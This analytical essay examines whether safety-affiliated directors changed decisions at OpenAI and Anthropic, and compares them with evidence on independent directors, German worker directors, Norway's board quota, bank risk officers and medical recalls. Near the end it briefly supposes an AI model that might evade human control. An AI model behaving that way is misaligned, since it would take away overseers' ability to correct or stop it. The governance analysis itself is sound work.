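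The same events support both amoral drift and double trouble, although the two theories sound like opposites. The directors of Ben & Jerry's announced a boycott and OpenAI's directors dismissed a chief executive, and in each case investors, staff or suppliers defeated them. The guardians did too much in the sense that they started fights they were likely to lose. Fried and Reiter themselves suggest that the directors of Ben & Jerry's may have misunderstood the limits of their power. If directors who can supposedly override investors keep losing to them, better preparation or more power to carry out decisions would address the problem more directly than more accountability to investors.

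### What three companies can prove

By the end of 2026 the three arrangements had run for a total of about 37 years, some 25 of them at Ben & Jerry's, with two public crises, or about one every 18 years. With so few cases, a standard 95% range for the underlying rate runs from one crisis every five years to one every 150. That range assumes the companies are similar enough to combine, which is doubtful for an ice cream brand and two AI developers.

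The evidence also lacks a comparison group. Fried and Reiter doubt that directors appointed by investors would have caused either crisis, but ordinary boards have expensive fights with chief executives too. Guardians' successes are harder to see than their failures. If the Vermont factory stayed open because of the directors, that counts in favour of the arrangement, and most of what they achieved in their two quiet decades would have been even less visible to the public.

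OpenAI fits the pattern less well than Ben & Jerry's. The threat to investors was serious, but those who kept their shares did extremely well. Fried and Reiter also think the dismissal may have made OpenAI less safe, since Sutskever, Murati and most of the directors who had voted for it eventually left. That is plausible, but OpenAI has since created a committee that can halt a release, and nobody knows what the company would look like if the directors had done nothing in 2023.

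Fried and Reiter don't claim that guardians always fail, and they say they don't know whether society is better off with OpenAI's. They also doubt that its present directors will cause another crisis soon, partly because OpenAI presumably chose them to behave differently. Fried worries about their successors. He told Gioino that such an arrangement "has to work for the long term", which the one at Ben & Jerry's did not.

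### Is harm to investors the right test?

OpenAI warned investors in its for-profit company in writing that they could lose everything and that it would be wise to see their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Unilever accepted the independent board to complete its purchase. Neither could expect that the guardians would never cost them money. Fried and Reiter accept this, so they count an arrangement as a failure only if the guardians also damage their own mission.

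That second part is very hard to judge when the mission is to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose directors delay a model, costing investors $10 billion, because they believe it has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. If they are right about the odds, the delay is worth it whenever the disaster would cost more than $1 trillion. Yet 99 times out of 100 the model would have been harmless, and in the remaining case nobody would see the disaster that the delay had prevented, so the only visible outcome would be the investors' losses.

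Directors could use the same reasoning to excuse almost any mistake, so a better test is what they knew at the time and whether their plan was likely to work. Both boards do badly on this test. The directors of Ben & Jerry's knew that Unilever ran the company's operations. OpenAI's directors knew that the staff held valuable shares and that Microsoft supplied the computers, but they had no convincing explanation ready for either the staff or Microsoft. Fried and Reiter's warning is most useful here, because people who feel sure of their mission may pay too little attention to whether an action will advance it.

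Fried and Reiter are less convincing about the remedy, which is to follow Anthropic in letting a large majority of investors remove the guardians. They were writing in May 2026, and ordinary investors have had much less chance of using that power since Anthropic went public. Fried and Reiter expect the threat of removal to deter guardians from going too far, and they doubt that investors would remove them when humanity was in danger. But investors may not recognise the danger. If the guardians put the risk of disaster at 4% and most shareholders think it is close to zero, the shareholders will consider the guardians unreasonable and vote to remove them, even if the guardians are right.

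## What AI company boards decided with and without safety-affiliated directors

Boards spend most of their time on less public decisions about money, structure and policy than the two crises by which Fried and Reiter judge guardians. Directors with safety ties sat on the OpenAI boards that created a for-profit arm and accepted Microsoft's investment, and no public document shows any of them voting against either decision. The board that replaced them planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business, but dropped the plan under pressure from two attorneys general. Anthropic relaxed parts of its safety policy after its one safety-affiliated director left. These events suggest that such directors matter, but each also has other plausible explanations.

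### OpenAI's for-profit arm

Karnofsky had been on the board for a few months when OpenAI's founders began planning a for-profit company in the summer of 2017. He apparently disliked the idea. That September, Zilis told Musk in an email that, according to Altman, Karnofsky was "irked by the move to for-profit" and might give more money if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit (Field, *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*). The email is weak evidence because Karnofsky's view reached Musk through two other people. OpenAI did stay a nonprofit for another year, but mainly because Musk demanded control of the new company and the other founders refused.

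OpenAI returned to the plan in 2018. In its counterclaims against Musk, OpenAI (2025) said that Altman, Brockman and Sutskever expected to need $10 billion to develop AGI, and that the board looked for a way to raise it while protecting the mission. The directors approved a "capped-profit" company, in which investors and employees could earn returns up to a fixed limit. Any profit beyond that would go to the nonprofit, whose board would stay in control.

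Legal documents shown to the jury confirmed that the board approved the 2018 agreement, according to *OpenAI*, The Verge's running coverage of the trial (Lopatto, Peters and Field, 2026). OpenAI formed the company in September 2018, two months before McCauley became a director, and announced it in March 2019. Karnofsky may therefore have been the only safety-affiliated director when the board approved the agreement, but his vote is not public.

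OpenAI's August 2018 term sheet gave its mission unusual protection. OpenAI told investors that the directors' duties "flow exclusively to the Nonprofit" and that it could reinvest all its cash instead of paying them. Karnofsky may have pressed for these terms, but OpenAI might have adopted them without him. Brockman and Sutskever had argued since 2017 that nobody should have absolute control over AGI, and they had just lost Musk's funding over that position.

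### Microsoft's investments

Microsoft invested in OpenAI three times while OpenAI had safety-affiliated directors. Heath quotes the terms from a filing by Musk's lawyers. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion and could earn up to 20 times that amount. In March 2021 it invested another $2 billion, which neither company announced, and could earn up to six times that amount. In 2023 it invested $10 billion. Its return was again limited to six times the investment, but that limit would rise by 20% a year.

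The initial caps on Microsoft's returns were $20 billion, $12 billion and $60 billion, for a total of $92 billion. Microsoft was apparently planning to earn all of it, since its planning documents from early 2023 set the same target, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). Its finance chief had written in an internal email that the 2019 cap was not "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". Under the 2023 agreement, the nonprofit would receive only 2% of OpenAI's profits until outside investors had earned a combined $261 billion.

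Wang (2026), in *Musk v. Altman live updates*, reports that Zilis voted for the 2023 deal. Toner's and McCauley's votes are not public. The board then had nine members, so they would have needed three other directors to vote with them to block the deal.

Much of the commercial pressure also came before any vote. According to Musk's lawyers, Microsoft told Altman that OpenAI needed $100 million in revenue to secure the next $10 billion, and OpenAI expanded its sales efforts to reach that target. By the time directors considered the investment, turning it down would have meant reversing a strategy management was already carrying out.

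Schizer, Musk's paid expert witness, testified that OpenAI's nonprofit gave up significant value in 2023 and again in the 2025 restructuring without properly assessing what it received in return. OpenAI's lawyer replied that the nonprofit's stake was now worth about $200 billion and asked whether it lacked money for any part of its mission. Schizer answered that it could have had more, The Mendocino Voice reported. The trial didn't settle this dispute because the judge adopted the jury's advisory verdict on the timing of Musk's claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

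### Releases, and a deal with Helion

OpenAI's board seems to have had little part in deciding which models to release. The company withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for most of 2019 because it feared misuse. Karnofsky and McCauley were directors at the time, but there is no public sign that the board made the decision. The board did not vote on ChatGPT's launch in 2022. In a deposition covered by Field and Lopatto, Toner testified that she wasn't surprised to have heard nothing beforehand, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things". She also said the methods of the joint safety panel with Microsoft became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Directors can't be blamed or credited for release decisions that never reached the board.

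OpenAI's directors considered a large agreement to buy electricity from Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had both invested. The two men disclosed their interests and did not vote. Zilis, who had no safety affiliation, raised a business concern, that Helion had not yet shown its technology worked at scale. Toner's and McCauley's views on the deal are unknown. Altman later testified that OpenAI had not done business with Helion but intended to if the technology worked.

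### What the former directors say they achieved

Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether its partnership with OpenAI had made concrete differences to OpenAI's activities, but it doesn't appear to have published an answer. People close to the organisation have described Karnofsky's role as making room for safety and governance concerns and encouraging OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. According to one second-hand account, his board seat led to positive changes that confidentiality agreements keep private. That may be true, but outsiders can't assess those changes.

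Critics worry that the $30 million grant helped OpenAI speed up AI development. Defenders reply that without it, OpenAI would have raised money from investors sooner and might have created its for-profit arm earlier. If they are right, the grant may have done more than Karnofsky's vote to delay the for-profit arm, which he reportedly disliked.

Toner and McCauley are more pessimistic about their own influence. Toner told the court that Altman's failure to inform the directors convinced her he "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role". McCauley testified that she increasingly doubted whether the nonprofit's board was meaningfully overseeing the business. They concluded in *The Economist* in May 2024 that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure for profit, and that governments needed to regulate AI. Both had reason to blame the structure and Altman rather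 than themselves, but they claimed fewer successes than directors defending their record normally would.

### The restructuring of 2024 and 2025

The new board's biggest decision was to replace the capped-profit structure. In its counterclaims, OpenAI said that competitors could offer investors and staff ordinary shares, which made its own profit interests hard to sell. The 2018 board had told investors to think of their money as a donation, but some recent investors had insisted on the right to withhold promised money or take back their investment with interest if OpenAI didn't simplify its structure.

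As late as 9 April 2025, OpenAI described a plan in which the nonprofit would exchange its rights for shares in a new public benefit corporation. OpenAI promised that the nonprofit would be among the best-funded in history, but did not say in its description of the plan that the nonprofit would keep control. On 5 May, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. In a letter to California's attorney general ten days later, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the business would "continue to be overseen and controlled by that nonprofit".

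OpenAI's directors had considered letting the nonprofit keep some control for their own reasons. On 10 February, a group of investors led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. The board commissioned legal and financial analyses and unanimously rejected the offer four days later. That month, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit's board, which would have helped to fend off a hostile takeover and answered critics who thought OpenAI was abandoning its mission.

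A court added some pressure in March. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused Musk's request to block the restructuring but offered an early trial because of the "potential for harm if a conversion contrary to law occurred", as another Fortune (2025) report put it. Former employees and other critics were also petitioning the attorneys general to intervene.

The board therefore drove the restructuring, including the removal of the profit caps, as investors wanted. The attorneys general were probably the main reason the nonprofit kept control, since OpenAI promised this only after talks with them. Without them, the nonprofit might have been left with only the special voting rights, a weaker substitute.

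The contrast between OpenAI's boards in 2018 and 2024 is the best evidence that safety-affiliated directors made a difference. The 2018 board, which included Karnofsky, created a for-profit company and kept control of it without a regulator insisting. By 2024 the board had no safety-affiliated director and was prepared to give up that control. But OpenAI also needed far more money by then, and its investors had more power over it. Altman and D'Angelo served on both boards, so new people can't entirely explain the change.

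OpenAI also disbanded two safety teams in 2024, its superalignment team and one that prepared for AGI. Campbell, who belonged to the second, testified that it would be difficult to achieve the mission without such work. Executives normally decide how to organise staff, and there is no public record of a board vote on either team.

### Anthropic's safety policy

Anthropic's board had four members in September 2023: the two Amodeis, Razavi and Muehlhauser. That month it approved the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in which Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. Any change to the policy needed the board's approval, and the board first had to consult the Trust, whose members then included Christiano.

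It isn't clear that either man's formal position mattered much. Anthropic credited METR, then part of Christiano's research group, with helping to develop the policy. An outside research group can influence a company in this way without a board seat.

Muehlhauser was still a director in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3. Its largest version beat GPT-4 on several tests, which upset people who believed Anthropic had committed not to push the frontier forward. There is no sign that he objected.

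Anthropic revised the policy several times after he left. In October 2024 it lengthened the usual interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, it stopped requiring its more dangerous models to be secure against sophisticated insiders. The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped most of its promise to pause on its own, arguing that a pause by one careful developer could leave less careful ones in the lead. It also committed to regular risk reports and some outside review.

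Under Anthropic's rules, the board had to approve these changes. Anthropic has not published a breakdown of the votes or the trustees' advice, and no director or trustee is publicly known to have dissented. Muehlhauser might have resisted the changes or accepted them. Some were reasonable corrections to a policy written before the company knew how to test for many of the dangers, and people who work on AI safety disagree about the rest.

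### The decisions compared

| Decision | Safety-affiliated directors present | Known votes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's for-profit arm, 2018 to 2019 | Karnofsky; McCauley from November 2018 | Board approved; individual votes unknown | Capped returns; nonprofit kept control |
| Microsoft's $1 billion, 2019 | Karnofsky, McCauley | Unknown | Accepted |
| Microsoft's $2 billion, March 2021 | McCauley, probably Karnofsky | Unknown | Accepted without an announcement |
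| Helion agreement, between 2020 and 2023 | McCauley; others depend on the date | Altman and Brockman did not vote | No business done by the time of Altman's deposition |
| ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | McCauley, Toner | No vote | Released without telling the board |
| Microsoft's $10 billion, 2023 | McCauley, Toner | Zilis in favour | Accepted |
| Proposal to remove D'Angelo, April 2023 | McCauley, Toner | No known vote | D'Angelo stayed |
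| Musk's offer for OpenAI's assets, February 2025 | None | Unanimously against | Rejected |
| OpenAI's restructuring, 2024 to 2025 | None | Unknown | Caps removed; nonprofit kept control after outside pressure |
| Anthropic's first safety policy, September 2023 | Muehlhauser | Board approved; individual votes unknown | Promise to pause if safeguards fell behind |
| Anthropic's policy changes, October 2024 and May 2025 | None | Individual votes unknown | Less frequent full tests; narrower security standard |
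| Anthropic's policy change, February 2026 | None | Individual votes unknown | Most of the promise to pause dropped; risk reports added |

The table contains no recorded votes by safety-affiliated directors. The trial exhibits that Field lists are mostly emails and text messages between founders, not board minutes. Outsiders couldn't distinguish a director who argued for a lower profit cap and then voted for the compromise from one who said nothing.

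The companies also chose when to invite these directors. OpenAI gave Karnofsky a seat when it was a small nonprofit that took money from donors, and Muehlhauser joined the board of Anthropic, whose founders already worried about AI risk. Cautious companies may be more willing to appoint such people. If so, the company's attitude explains both the appointments and the board's decisions. As a company becomes more commercial, it may lose interest in both appointing safety-affiliated directors and making cautious decisions.

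Other pressures on the boards also changed, and they bias the comparison in opposite directions. OpenAI grew from an organisation hoping to raise $10 billion into one valued at $852 billion in May 2026. That gave later boards more reason to favour investors, so the comparison may exaggerate what the earlier directors achieved. But later boards also faced pressure from attorneys general and new AI laws, which may have made them look more careful than they otherwise would have. OpenAI paused training in August 2026, when its board had a safety expert but no safety-affiliated director.

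The evidence is fairly solid that having one or two safety-affiliated directors did not stop OpenAI from becoming a commercial company, even though it had chosen to give them seats and was then under less financial pressure. They were always a minority, so this is weak evidence about what a majority could do.

The safety-affiliated directors' best-documented successes protected the board's independence. In April 2023, Altman proposed that D'Angelo should leave the board. Brockman supported the proposal for a different reason, saying that D'Angelo's role as both customer and director was causing confusion inside the company. Toner phoned Altman and persuaded him to discuss the problem with D'Angelo first, and the proposal went no further. She later learned that Altman had told D'Angelo only that he disliked Quora's use of Anthropic's models. Toner didn't need any knowledge of AI safety to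 intervene, but her call helped keep an independent director on the board.

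## What studies of other industries say about who sits on a board

Five safety-affiliated directors at two companies are too few to show what effect such directors have, especially since the companies chose them. Economists have data on thousands of boards in other industries, and can study what happened when a few laws forced companies to change their boards. Those laws provide the best evidence that a board's membership affects what a company does. The effect seems to depend on what the new directors know, which decisions they can influence and whose interests they serve.

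### Why simple comparisons mislead

Bhagat and Black (1998), in *The Non-Correlation between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance*, found that companies whose boards were more independent did no better on profits, share prices or growth between 1985 and 1995. They studied 934 of the largest American companies and scored each board, as it stood in early 1991, by subtracting the share of directors who were insiders from the share who were independent. A board with eight independent directors and two executives would score 0.6.

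They also found that unprofitable companies tended to add independent directors. This makes the first result hard to interpret, because a simple comparison will make those directors look useless even when they help. At AI companies, a simple comparison would probably make safety researchers on boards look more effective than they are, because companies that are already cautious may be more willing to appoint them.

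Researchers can avoid this problem by studying a law that holds every company to the same standard, because some companies must replace several directors while others already comply. They compare how the two groups change after the law takes effect, a method called difference in differences. The method works only if the two groups would have changed in similar ways without the law, and critics of these studies usually dispute that assumption.

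Estimates of how outside directors affect profits can depend heavily on the method used. In a draft of *When Are Outside Directors Effective?*, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2007) estimated the effect twice, once from ordinary changes in board membership and once from changes that new rules had forced. For companies that outsiders could easily understand, the estimate from ordinary changes was about a sixth of the estimate from forced changes.

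### Independent directors and the cost of information

After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required listed American companies to have only independent directors on their audit committees. The stock exchanges soon required most of the board to be independent too. Of the 2,897 companies in the draft's sample, 36% did not meet the audit committee rule in 2000. By 2005 these companies had raised their share of independent directors by about 11 percentage points more than the others had.

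On average, this made no clear difference to performance. But Duchin and colleagues expected the effect to depend on how hard it was for an outsider to understand the business. They measured this by how many financial analysts followed a company, how wrong the analysts' profit forecasts were and how much they disagreed. They combined the three measures into an index, C, which runs from 1 (easy to understand) to 3 (hard). Their estimates imply that adding ten percentage points of outside directors changed the return on assets, in percentage points, by about

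6.3 − 3.4C

The return rose by 2.9 points at the easiest companies and fell by 3.9 points at the hardest. The effect changes sign at an index of about 1.85, close to the middle of the scale, so the gains and losses roughly cancel out. That may be why earlier studies found no effect. The published version, by Duchin and colleagues (2010), reports the same pattern.

Bowen (2017), in *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?*, compares two groups of companies subject to the same rules. Some complied without replacing anyone, because directors they already had met the new definition of independence. Others had to bring in new directors. Bowen argues that chance largely determined which group a company fell into, and finds that the companies that kept their directors did significantly better and put a 28.3% higher share of their investment into research and acquisitions.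 On this account, the departing directors knew things about the business that their replacements didn't.

Bowen is more pessimistic than Duchin and colleagues about forcing boards to add independent directors, but both suggest that outsiders do worst where knowledge of the company matters most. That is discouraging for AI companies, where even the developers may not know what a new model can do. A specialist such as Christiano needs less help than a banker to understand a safety test, at least if he hears about it.

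Independent directors can also make a company easier for outsiders to understand. *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?* examined companies that had to add independent directors and found that the gap between what insiders and outsiders knew changed afterwards. It concludes that companies can adjust how open they are to suit their board. In Adams and Ferreira's model, by contrast, a chief executive may tell a stricter board less. In practice, listed companies have to publish audited accounts, which limits how much an executive can hide about the company's finances. AI companies have only recently begun to face similar requirements on safety.

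More committee work doesn't seem to be enough either. In an early draft, Adams, Ragunathan and Tumarkin (2015) found that committees' share of American boards' activity rose from 36% to 47% after Sarbanes-Oxley, with no apparent gain for shareholders. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee isn't meant to raise the share price, so this finding doesn't show that it is useless. Similarly, if a safety director persuaded a company to delay a profitable but dangerous model, the delay would count as poor performance in all the studies that measure success by profit.

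### Worker directors in Germany

Germany's worker directors are a closer parallel to safety-affiliated directors than independent directors are. Worker directors are on the board to bring in a particular group's point of view, whereas independent directors are supposed to serve the company as a whole.

German companies have two boards. An executive board runs the business, and a supervisory board appoints and dismisses the executives, sets their pay and approves large investments. Until 1994, workers elected at least a third of the supervisory board at nearly all stock corporations. The government then wanted to abolish this rule for companies with up to 500 employees, and the opposition wanted to keep it. In a last-minute compromise, parliament abolished it only for those founded on or after 10 August 1994. Older companies had to keep their worker directors and could not easily avoid this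 by reincorporating.

*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2020) compares 229 stock corporations founded within two years of the reform. A company founded in July 1994 should be much like one founded in September, except that workers help to supervise the first. The paper finds no sign that companies rushed or delayed their founding to influence which rule applied. It also uses more than 12,000 limited liability companies, which the reform did not affect, as a further check.

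Worker directors had no detectable effect on pay. After adjusting for the kind of workers each company employed, Jäger and colleagues estimated an increase of between 0.4% and 2.3%, too small to distinguish from zero. In their main comparisons, they could rule out an increase of more than 4%. Workers also did not receive a larger share of the company's income.

The study found that companies with worker directors had roughly 55% to 80% more fixed assets (such as buildings and machines) per employee, though with wide margins of error. Some economists had predicted that worker directors would discourage investment, since owners would expect workers to take part of the return. One explanation for the finding is that worker directors care more than shareholders do about keeping the company going for decades.

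Jäger and colleagues suggest three reasons for the lack of an effect on pay, and they all have some bearing on AI companies:

1. Shareholders' representatives always keep a majority. A minority may have real influence, but probably only over matters that the majority doesn't care much about, and wages are not one of those.
2. The supervisory board doesn't set wages directly, just as OpenAI's board has not usually decided when to release a model.
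3. Worker directors owe their legal duty to the company, not to the workers who elected them. This is where OpenAI differs most, since the Foundation's directors owe their duty to its mission.

In November 2023, Toner and McCauley held two of OpenAI's six board seats, the same share that German workers had. But workers can vote German worker directors out, and these directors often have a trade union's support and usually sit on the works council that negotiates with management. If they couldn't raise wages with a third of the seats, two directors without comparable support were unlikely to stop OpenAI from becoming more commercial. They might have had more success with something that cost investors less, such as a bigger budget for safety research.

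Equal representation may work differently. Jäger and colleagues cite an older study by Jan Svejnar, which found that wages rose by about 6% in the German coal, iron and steel industries after workers gained half the board seats in 1951. This evidence is weaker because the study compares whole industries, where wages could have diverged for many other reasons. But it fits the idea that a group needs enough votes to block decisions before it can win on what matters most to the other side.

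### Norway's gender quota

In December 2005 Norway gave its public limited companies two years to fill roughly 40% of their shareholder-elected board seats with women. Companies that refused faced liquidation, and all had complied by April 2008. The politicians behind the quota wanted equality and weren't trying to change any particular business decision, so the quota is a fairly good test of whether new directors change what a board decides.

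Matsa and Miller (2012), in a working paper called *A Female Style in Corporate Leadership?*, studied 104 listed Norwegian companies. The typical board went from about one woman to two, and lost about one man. They matched each company with similar ones in three groups that the quota didn't cover, namely unlisted companies in Norway and both listed and unlisted companies elsewhere in Scandinavia. Their main estimate for profits combines the four groups:

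(change at listed Norwegian companies − change at unlisted Norwegian companies) − (change at listed companies elsewhere − change at unlisted companies elsewhere)

The first bracket removes the effect of anything that happened to all Norwegian companies, such as a recession, and the second does the same for anything that happened to listed companies across the region. The remaining difference is a fall in annual profits equal to 4.1% of assets.

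Higher labour costs accounted for nearly all of this. Revenue, other costs, mergers and joint ventures hardly changed, but the companies cut fewer jobs. In a typical year, 32% of companies in the sample reduced their workforce by more than 1%, and the quota lowered that probability by 25 percentage points. The effects were largest at companies that had no women on their boards beforehand, as one would expect if the new directors caused them. Matsa and Miller's estimate of the effect on total employment is less certain, ranging from about 12% to 36% depending on how they treat a few unusual companies.

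They found signs that the new directors worked partly by choosing executives who thought as they did, and partly by influencing the existing ones. A board that hires the chief executive can therefore affect many decisions it never votes on. Altman was already running OpenAI when Toner joined its board. She and her colleagues later replaced him, but neither of the chief executives they chose lasted a week.

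The financial crisis is a serious alternative explanation for this result. Eckbo, Nygaard and Thorburn (2022), in *Valuation Effects of Norway's Board Gender-Quota Law Revisited*, looked at 409 public limited companies and 1,687 large private ones. They found a similar fall in profits in data up to 2009. The fall disappeared when they extended the data to 2013, and a year-by-year breakdown showed a clear drop only in 2008. They concluded that the crisis had probably affected the two kinds of company differently.

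Miller replied that this pattern would be expected if companies kept their workers through the recession, because they would pay the extra wages during the bad years and recover faster afterwards. Both explanations predict a drop in profits in 2008, so profits alone can't show which is right. The layoff figures are more direct evidence for Matsa and Miller, but they come from the same years and depend on the same comparison groups. The effect on layoffs is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

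Researchers have also disagreed about how the quota affected share prices. Kenneth Ahern and Amy Dittmar reported in 2012 that investors had reacted badly when Norway's trade minister, Ansgar Gabrielsen, unexpectedly backed a quota in a newspaper interview in February 2002. Eckbo and colleagues found that Gabrielsen had publicly withdrawn his support the next day. Using the earlier study's method, they found that share prices also fell after the withdrawal, even though it made a quota less likely. When they accounted for the tendency of share prices to move together, they found no clear effect from either event.

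Ahern and Dittmar also estimated a long-term loss in value of about 20% at companies whose boards had been all male. That result disappeared when Eckbo and colleagues left out five large state-controlled companies, which already had many women directors and came through the crisis well for other reasons. Since leaving out five companies overturned a finding about a whole stock exchange, a comparison of two AI companies deserves little weight.

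Bertrand, Black and colleagues found in *Breaking the Glass Ceiling* that the women who joined boards after the quota were better qualified than those who had served before, and that the pay gap within boards narrowed. But they found no robust evidence that the quota benefited other women at these companies, whom its supporters most wanted to help. If Matsa and Miller are right, the quota's clearest effect was an unintended one, on layoffs. Safety-affiliated directors could also have unintended effects, as when Toner helped to keep D'Angelo on OpenAI's board.

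In the most recent study from Norway, *Director informativeness following board gender balancing*, Eckbo and Ødegaard (2025) examined directors' purchases of shares in their own companies between 1997 and 2016. Investors watch these purchases because a director may know something they don't. Before the gender quota, share prices hardly reacted when a woman on the board bought shares. Afterwards, they rose about as much as they did when a man bought. Investors evidently thought the new directors had fairly quickly become as well informed as their colleagues. The price reaction measures only directors' reputation with investors, and neither men nor women went on to earn unusual returns, but the result suggests that a board can take in people from outside the usual circle without becoming less well informed.

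The German workers held a third of the seats and the Norwegian women only slightly more, yet only the women appear to have changed an important decision. This may be because shareholders elected the women and could expect to agree with them on most aims, which gave other directors less reason to treat them as opponents. Avoiding layoffs in a short recession can also benefit shareholders in the long run. A safety-affiliated director would probably do better proposing measures that also benefit shareholders, such as testing that makes a product more reliable, than demanding that the company cancel the product.

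### Financial experts and risk officers at banks

Unlike ice cream makers and factories, banks and AI companies can make mistakes that cause rare but very large harm to people who have no dealings with them. After the 2008 crisis, many people thought bank directors hadn't understood what their banks were doing and that boards needed more experts.

*Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the financial crisis. Those banks performed slightly better in the good years and much worse during the crisis. In a 2010 draft, Minton and colleagues reported that the damage was greater at larger banks.

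No law forced these banks to appoint experts, so the selection problem applies here too. A bank that planned to take more risk may have wanted directors who understood complicated investments. In the 2012 version, Minton and colleagues rule out one form of this explanation, that a powerful chief executive picked experts who would approve anything. They can't rule out that shareholders and directors all wanted a riskier bank.

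The paper's interpretation is that the experts did their job. Before the crisis, taking more risk seemed good for shareholders, and directors who understood the risks were more comfortable taking them. If that is right, expertise makes directors better at pursuing whatever aim they already have. This matters for proposals such as Fan and Nguyen's to require safety experts on a board committee, because an expert who has to weigh shareholders' returns might use that knowledge to find the riskiest release that still seems defensible. Kolter must consider only OpenAI's mission when deciding on safety, which removes the incentive that the bankers had, at least on paper.

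Risk managers below the board may matter as much as the directors. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) scored large American banks on the standing of risk management within the bank. The score included whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among its five best-paid executives, and how often the board's risk committee met. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, a lower risk of extreme losses, and better share performance during it.

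A careful bank might both pay its risk officer well and lend cautiously, so part of this relationship probably reflects the bank's general attitude to risk. *Risk governance*, a study of American banks after regulators had intervened, found better performance and a lower risk of extreme losses at banks whose boards set formal limits on how much risk they would accept, but it has a similar limitation.

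These two studies suggest questions about AI companies that are easier to answer than how much influence a director has in private. Outsiders could ask whether the head of safety is a senior executive, how that person's pay compares with the head of product's, and who can dismiss them, the board or the chief executive. The comparison with banks does not extend to measuring risk. A bank can estimate its losses from thousands of past loans, and its regulator can check the calculation, but an AI company has no such history for a model that might evade human control.

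### Women directors and product recalls

When a medical company discovers that a product it has sold is dangerous, it has to decide how soon to recall it. The timing of recalls is closer than wages or share prices to the decisions that directors from AI safety organisations might influence. *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions* (Kaitlin Wowak, George Ball and colleagues, 2021) examined 4,271 recalls by 92 listed American medical companies between 2002 and 2013.

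For the most serious defects, companies with women on their boards announced a recall 28 days sooner than companies with all-male boards, a reduction of about 35% in the time taken. They also announced more than twice as many recalls for minor defects, where managers have more choice about whether to act. The extra recalls could mean that their products were worse, but that would not explain why they recalled products with serious defects sooner.

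Companies choose their own directors, and a company that takes safety seriously may also be more willing to appoint women. The 28-day difference is therefore an association, and the true effect could be much smaller. Boards also don't decide most recalls, so the directors would have had to influence them indirectly, perhaps by asking managers more questions or by leading managers to expect questions.

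Recalls have strong legal backing that AI releases lack. The US Food and Drug Administration classifies recalls by how dangerous the defect is, publishes them and can put pressure on a company that delays, so a director who argues for a quick recall can point to what the regulator will do. A company can also, at least in principle, take back a faulty pacemaker or stop selling it, but nobody can recall an AI model once its weights (the numbers that make it work) are public.

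### How close the comparisons come

The table sets the main studies beside OpenAI's present arrangement.

| Case | Seats held by the directors in question | What researchers can observe | Legal backing for the seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duchin and colleagues | Often a majority | Profits and share prices every year | Federal law and stock exchange rules |
| Jäger and colleagues | One third | Wages and investment every year | National law, upheld by the constitutional court |
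| Matsa and Miller | A little over a third | Layoffs and profits every year | National law, with liquidation as the penalty |
| Minton and colleagues | Varied | Risk every year; one crisis | None; banks chose their experts |
| Wowak and colleagues | Varied | Thousands of recalls | None; companies chose their directors |
| OpenAI Foundation, 2026 | Two of eleven | A few announced pauses and delays | An agreement with California that protects the committee's powers but doesn't require safety experts |

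The largest gap is that researchers may be unable to observe enough years of data to detect even an enormous benefit. Suppose that AI companies without safety-affiliated directors each had a 4% chance of a catastrophe in any year, and that appointing such directors cut the risk to 2%. To detect that difference by the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 1,100 company-years of data from each group. With five companies in each group, that would take more than two centuries.

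Getting evidence sooner requires measuring events that happen more often. Wowak and colleagues counted the days between a company learning of a defect and acting on it, and the same measure would work for AI. A company could record when its staff first reported a dangerous capability or a failed safeguard, when the board heard about it, and when the company paused, fixed or released the model. The two delays that OpenAI's committee formally requested would be useful data if the company published their dates and lengths.

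Such records wouldn't solve the selection problem, because companies would still choose their own directors. If a rule required safety expertise on the boards of only some developers, such as those above a certain size, researchers could compare companies on either side of the cutoff. Germany's 1994 compromise made this kind of comparison possible by accident. But so few companies build the most advanced models that hardly any would fall just below the cutoff.
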